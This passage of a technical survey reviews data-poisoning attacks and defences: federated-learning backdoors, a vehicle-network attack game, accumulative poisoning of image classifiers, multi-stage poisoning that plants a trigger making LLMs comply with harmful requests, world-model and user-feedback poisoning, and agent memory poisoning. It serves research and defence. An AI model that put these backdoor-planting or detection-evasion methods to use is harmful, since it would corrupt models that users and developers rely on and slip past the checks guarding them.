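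Not knowing the attacker's aim is harder to remedy. When the server knew which label the backdoor should produce but not the trigger that activates it, the backdoor still succeeded nearly half the time at the end of training. When it knew the trigger but not the label, the defence was unstable because it sometimes guarded the wrong label. Reconstructing the trigger from the global model during training helped considerably. But this works only if the server already suspects a backdoor, and the attacker's aim may not be on the server's list of possible aims.

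Another approach is to infer whether clients are trustworthy rather than what their goals are. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) models the server's problem as a partially observable decision process in which each client's trustworthiness is hidden. The server gathers evidence over many rounds and gives less weight to clients that seem untrustworthy.

*StratFL* (Twarakavi and Nadendla, 2026) models a server and an attacker that each form beliefs about the other. The server estimates which clients are malicious from how their updates affect the loss on 1,000 private images. The attacker estimates how much weight the server gives the malicious clients, and does less damage so that the server keeps trusting them. With ten clients on MNIST, accuracy stayed above 99 per cent with up to seven of them malicious, whereas accuracy under the coordinate-wise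 median collapsed at five.

This attacker is weak, however, because it can shrink or reverse its honest gradient but cannot enlarge it or search for a less conspicuous direction, as the learned attacker does. The printed belief formula also has the wrong sign, since it assigns a higher probability of being malicious to clients whose updates reduce the loss. The experiments presumably used a corrected version.

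### A one-shot game between vehicles

Some models have no sequence of decisions. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) considers cars that jointly train a detector of false safety messages. In compromised cars, the attacker alters a tenth of the genuine messages to resemble false ones but keeps their labels, so the detector learns to accept messages that resemble false ones. The defence looks for messages whose features do not fit their labels, then relabels or removes them.

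Each side makes one choice, to attack or not and to defend or not. Let h₀ be the attack's success rate without the defence and h₁ its success rate with it. If attacking costs less than h₁, the attacker always attacks, and if it costs more than h₀, never. In between, provided the defence costs less than h₀ − h₁, both sides randomise:

probability of defending = (h₀ − cost of attack)/(h₀ − h₁)

probability of attacking = cost of defence/(h₀ − h₁)

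As a hypothetical example, if h₀ is 0.8, h₁ is 0.2, the cost of attack is 0.5 and the cost of defence is 0.3, then both probabilities are one half and the defender's expected loss is 0.40. A defender who could publicly commit to defending slightly more than half the time would deter the attack and lose only about 0.15, the average cost of the defence. The order of moves can therefore affect the defender's loss as much as the quality of the defence does.

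The model does not include time or the learner's state, so the attacker cannot wait for a good moment, build on earlier damage or respond to the defence. Its success rates are also fixed at values that Sagduyu and colleagues measured for one attack and one defence. Part of that defence checks for near-identical messages, because the attack overwrites the chosen features with the same values every time. An attacker who varied those values could probably avoid this check and raise h₁. If h₁ rose to 0.55 in the example, the attacker would attack every time, and the defence would no longer be worth using.

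## Deep networks and language models

Attacks on large models usually simplify the decision process even more than the learned attack on federated learning does. Most involve no planning over future updates, and in many the attacker chooses all the poisoned data before training starts.

### A state with millions of numbers

ResNet18 has about 11 million parameters, so with momentum the attacker's state contains about 22 million numbers. A language model with 8 billion parameters is about 700 times larger. To learn a policy for such a model, an attacker would need many simulated training runs and a policy network that accepts a state this large. Planning h steps ahead means differentiating through h updates of the whole model.

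One way around this is to attack a small part of the system. Bose and colleagues certify a linear reward model whose features come from a fixed language model, so the state is short. Another way is to replace the learner with a surrogate. In *Learning to Attack*, the attacker calculates an approximate state from its copy of the bandit. By the paper's estimate, differences between the copy and the bandit add at most 4 units to the attacker's regret over 200 attacks, while the search for good attacks adds about 50. However, that bandit is far simpler than a language model.

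An attacker could also summarize the model with a few features, such as its accuracy. But two networks with the same accuracy can respond very differently to the same batch, and an attacker can create such a difference on purpose.

### A quiet phase before the damage

*Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) splits the attack into two phases. In the first, the attacker alters the data so that accuracy hardly changes but the network becomes sensitive to one particular trigger batch. In the second, that batch ruins the model in a single update, before an operator who monitors accuracy can react.

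Let L be the loss on separate validation data and Lᵗʳ the loss on the trigger batch. For a small learning rate, an update on the trigger batch changes the validation loss as follows:

L(θ′) ≈ L(θ) − η k(θ), with k(θ) = ∇L(θ) · ∇Lᵗʳ(θ)

On a healthy model k is usually positive, because learning from one batch also helps on others. A greedy attacker alters the trigger batch to make k negative. Pang and colleagues' attacker also changes θ beforehand. It chooses each quiet batch so that the batch's gradient points as far as possible in the direction

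∇Lᶜˡᵉᵃⁿ(θ) + λ ∇k(θ)

where Lᶜˡᵉᵃⁿ is the loss on the unaltered batch. The first term keeps the model learning normally, and the second lowers k. Calculating ∇k involves second derivatives, which for ResNet18 would fill a matrix with about 10¹⁴ entries. Automatic differentiation finds the necessary products without ever building this matrix.

In a one-parameter example (a new calculation), suppose the validation loss is ½θ² and the trigger batch's loss is ½(θ − 1)². Then k(θ) = θ(θ − 1). At θ = 0, where the validation loss is lowest, a small step on the trigger batch does almost no harm. k is lowest at θ = 0.5, where it equals −0.25. The quiet phase therefore has to move the model away from θ = 0, which raises the validation loss even if accuracy stays the same. As with the linear classifier whose answers flipped all at once, an operator who watches the loss is more likely to notice the attack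 than one who watches accuracy.

This attacker adapts by reading the current model before it alters each batch, but it does not solve a decision process. The correct objective depends on the model at the end of the quiet phase, which the attacker cannot know in advance, so it uses the current model instead. The method works because k lets the attacker measure progress at every step, which the short-sighted attacker in the toy example could not do.

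The algorithm takes the clean version of the trigger batch as an input from the beginning, so the attacker must know that version in advance. This is easy for an attacker who supplies the whole batch, but one who waits for an innocent batch would have to predict it.

### What the quiet phase achieves

Pang and colleagues trained ResNet18 on clean CIFAR-10 images for 20,000 updates before the attack. They simulated online learning, where the attacker alters images, and federated learning, where the attacker alters the gradients that clients send. In the online rows of the table, each pixel can change by at most 6 per cent of its range. In the federated rows, the server clips gradients to a length of 10.

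| Setting | Quiet phase | Trigger batch | Accuracy before and after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online | No | Clean | 83.38% → 84.07% |
| Online | No | Poisoned | 83.38% → 80.85% |
| Online | Yes | Clean | 80.90% → 76.94% |
| Online | Yes | Poisoned, re-optimised throughout | 80.02% → 71.10% |
| Federated | No | Poisoned | 83.38% → 72.07% |
| Federated | Yes | Clean | 82.09% → 27.66% |

The paper's headline result, the fall to 27.66 per cent, comes from the federated simulation after 1,000 quiet updates. In the online simulation, which is closer to the learners in most of the earlier sections, the quiet phase led to drops of 3 to 12 points. The 12-point drop also required raising the optimiser's momentum factor from 0.9 to 1.1, which an attacker who can only alter data could not do. Without that increase, the largest drop was 11 points, with pixel changes of up to 10 per cent. When the attacker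 could alter only a tenth of each batch, the drop was about 2 points with a fixed trigger batch and 6 with a re-optimised one.

In the federated case without clipping, one greedy update with a large enough gradient reduced accuracy to 10 per cent, so the attacker did not need a quiet phase. With a clipping length of 0.1, the attack that had reduced accuracy to 27.66 per cent left it at 81 per cent. Such tight clipping also slows ordinary learning, as the running average does.

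*Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) repeats the attack on three image datasets and looks for a way to detect it. Because the attacker designs each poisoned image for the current model, an older copy of the model tends to respond to it differently. The defence compares the two models' outputs and modifies images for which the outputs differ too much. With a second architecture, VGG11, the comparison clearly separated poisoned from clean images only when the older copy was saved at least 28 passes through the data earlier.

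On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced an undefended network's accuracy from 86.3 to 50.4 per cent. The defence kept accuracy at 77.3 per cent, but plain gradient clipping kept it at 75.1. In this replication, the quiet phase lasted one batch on average and lowered accuracy by more than 10 points even before the trigger batch.

Zhu and colleagues then penalized the attacker for differences between the old and new models. As they increased the penalty, the final drop shrank from 30 points to 5. An attacker that hides from the detector therefore gives up most of the damage it could do. But they measured these drops on an undefended network, so the figures do not show how much damage such an attacker could do to a learner that uses the defence.

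### Poisoning several stages of language-model training

After its initial training, a language model usually learns to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then learns from pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on these pairs. The alternative is to train a reward model on them and then use PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to make the language model's answers score highly. Each stage gives an attacker another opportunity to poison the data, and each starts from the model that the previous stage produced.

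In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poison these stages separately and together. The attacker wants a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests when a secret signal is present and refuse them otherwise. The success rate is how often the final model answers harmful requests that contain the signal. The experiments use Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters and three versions of Qwen3 with 1.7 to 8 billion.

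When the attacker poisoned 2 per cent of the examples that teach refusal (about 90), the attack succeeded over 90 per cent of the time immediately after fine-tuning. Clean preference training then reduced the success rate to almost zero. The table shows the results for the smallest model when the attacker also poisoned the DPO stage.

| Poisoned refusal examples | Poisoned preference pairs | Final success rate |
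|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues call the two contributions additive and compare attacks with the same total budget of 1.5 per cent. This total is hard to interpret because it adds shares of different datasets. In the fourth row, 0.5 per cent of the refusal examples is only about 23 examples. The effects are also not additive in the ordinary sense, since fine-tuning poison alone had no effect after clean DPO. The result is better described as an interaction, in which a backdoor that clean training has apparently removed makes later poison more effective.

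The interaction was stronger with PPO. Neither poisoning up to 5 per cent of the reward model's preference pairs nor poisoning the fine-tuning data had almost any effect alone, but the combination worked on the larger models. The text describes the smallest model as entirely resistant, but the caption of a chart of successful combined attacks attributes them to that model.

A clean training stage between two poisoned ones can keep a backdoor from carrying over. In one experiment, Llama went through poisoned fine-tuning, clean DPO, and then PPO with a poisoned reward model. The DPO stage largely suppressed the backdoor, and the poisoned PPO stage did not restore it. A backdoor planted during DPO, however, persisted into PPO.

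These combined results apply to one adversary who uses the same signal at every stage, or to conspirators who share it. Sanderson and colleagues also tested two adversaries who were unaware of each other and used different signals. With DPO as the second stage, each signal had its own effect, and the later adversary's effect dominated when both signals were present. With PPO, the first signal had no measurable effect and the second had almost none. These two-adversary results are much weaker evidence of a joint threat than the single-adversary results.

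The attack is sequential, but the attacker does not solve a decision problem. The attacker poisons randomly chosen examples, and the researchers set the amount for each stage in advance, so the attacker's actions at the second stage do not depend on the model the first stage produced.

### Poisoning a world model

A world model predicts how an environment will change in response to an agent's actions. A robot can use one to test plans in simulation before it moves. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) attacks such a model while a developer adapts it to local data. The main tests use TD-MPC2, an agent that plans by model predictive control. Its world model trains on a million clean transitions, each recording a state, an action and the next state, and then on 5,000 more. The attacker can alter 10 per cent of these 5,000, and changes only the recorded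 next state.

The full problem is bilevel and takes too much computation to solve, so Hu and colleagues split it in two. They first search for a target model θ† that leads the agent to plan badly in the real environment but predicts that environment fairly accurately. They then alter the 500 transitions that fit θ† worst, so that the training gradient on the poisoned data points towards θ†. An extra term keeps the altered transitions about as far from the clean model's predictions as genuine ones are.

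The table gives the agent's average total reward on four of the twelve tasks. The last column shows what would happen if the attacker could install the target model directly.

| Task | No attack | Random changes | Planned attack | Target model installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walking | 868 | 826 | 775 | 307 |
| Dog running | 637 | 607 | 478 | 270 |
| Pushing an object | 1,784 | 1,476 | 1,641 | 1,464 |
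| Stacking cubes | 170 | 137 | 141 | 106 |

Across all twelve tasks, the planned attack lowered the reward by 4 to 25 per cent. On pushing and stacking, random changes did at least as much harm, so planning gave the attacker no advantage there. These results come from settings that favour concealment, and the attack did more damage when Hu and colleagues relaxed them.

The large gap between the last two columns for the walking and running tasks shows a weakness of choosing the target first. The search for θ† does not account for whether the available data can move the model there. In Lessard and colleagues' control problem, by contrast, the teacher chooses examples that bring the model exactly to the target.

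A detector that looked for unusual prediction errors in the incoming data did little better than chance. Another defence, which discards the transitions that fit the original model worst, made the attack more harmful, perhaps because it removed clean data. Monitoring the finished model's prediction error could work better on some tasks. The average error rose from 8 to 17 per cent on the pushing task, but only from 5.2 to 6.4 per cent on dog running.

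The decision process in this paper is the robot's. The attacker computes the poisoned data once, before fine-tuning begins, and does not observe the model as it changes. Sun and Zheng's earlier attack on federated learning, by contrast, responds to each new global model.

### Learning from users

Some developers train on their users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on one type of positive reaction to the Meta AI chatbot's messages. Only about 0.1 per cent of messages receive this reaction, so a small group of determined users could in principle supply a noticeable share of these reactions.

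*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can write prompts and rate the answers but cannot write the answers. The attacker uses prompts that sometimes elicit the unwanted answer, then rates that answer positively when it appears. The main experiments train a language model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 rated answers, a tenth of them poisoned. They use KTO, a training method that learns from individual positive and negative ratings.

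On questions with two possible answers, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal between 51 and 65 per cent of the time, up from 5 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so at the lower end the model had stopped rejecting the claim but had not clearly adopted it. On open-ended questions, the model did not repeat the claim at these amounts of poison. Even with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, only 16 per cent of answers repeated it. The model picked up insecure programming habits more easily, and they appeared in 60 per cent of its open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact.

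They also describe the results with DPO as comparable, but the published rates are much lower, at 11 per cent for two-choice questions and 5 per cent for open-ended ones.

For false financial news, the attack's success on two-choice questions depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model chose the false claim 73 per cent of the time, up from 34 per cent before training. By contrast, an attacker with 1 per cent of the data in Kloft and Laskov's detector can move the centre only 0.01 radii on average, because the clean points pull it back. Hillel and colleagues conjecture that ordinary feedback is mostly unrelated to the attacker's claim and so does little to cancel it. If so, limiting the attacker's share protects a large model much less than it protects a running average, unless the clean data cover the same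 subject.

The delay between feedback and training disappears in language models that update their parameters during a conversation, which makes them online learners in the full sense. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026) reports that attacks on such models succeeded more often with updates switched on than in matched conversations without them. Most of the increase vanished when the model still answered the attacker's queries but trained on unrelated text, so training on those queries caused most of the increase. Screening the user's inputs flagged every attack before the final request. A detector based on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, missed every successful attack on Qwen3-8B.

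The state of an agent that stores what it learns includes more than its parameters θ. *Zombie Agents* (2026) writes this state as (θ, M), where M is an external memory, and studies attacks on M with θ fixed. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes attacks on the rules and skills that agents derive from experience. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that when the parameters do change, a model can drift across a safety boundary even though each version passes its own check. For example, if a check allows each version to be 1 per cent worse than the last, the twentieth could be 18 per cent worse than the original.

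### Which of these attackers adapt

The clearest example of a learned, adaptive attacker against deep networks is in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025), where the learner's parameters stay fixed during use. The learner is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and it chooses its actions by reading a record of earlier states, actions and rewards. The attacker alters the rewards within a budget. Training alternates between the attacker and the learner, and one version of the attacker is itself a transformer that reads the record and can respond to the learner's defences. The attacker can work without the learner's parameters because the record contains what the learner has learned about its current task.

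| Work | Does the attacker react during training or use? | How it chooses the poison |
|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | Yes, to the current model | Gradients at the current model, without planning |
| Zhu and colleagues | Yes, to the current and an older model | The same, with a penalty for being detectable |
| *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* | Yes, to the history of play | A learned policy |
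| Sanderson and colleagues | No | Random examples, with amounts set for each stage |
| Hu and colleagues | No | One calculation before fine-tuning |
| Hillel and colleagues | No | A prepared set of ratings for one round of training |

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) also describes a fixed attack, since the attacker can only flip labels in an existing preference dataset.

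For the language-model experiments, the success rates of fixed attacks are lower bounds on what an adaptive attacker with the same access could achieve. The table for the smallest Qwen3 model gives an idea of how much feedback could help. With 0.5 per cent of the refusal examples poisoned, 1 per cent of the preference pairs was enough for complete success, but without the earlier poison the attacker needed up to 2 per cent. If there is an even chance that the developer finds and removes the poisoned refusal examples, an attacker with a fixed plan must poison 2 per cent of the pairs to prepare for the worse case. An attacker who can test the model between the two stages needs 1.5 per cent on average. The developer can prevent this testing by keeping intermediate models private.
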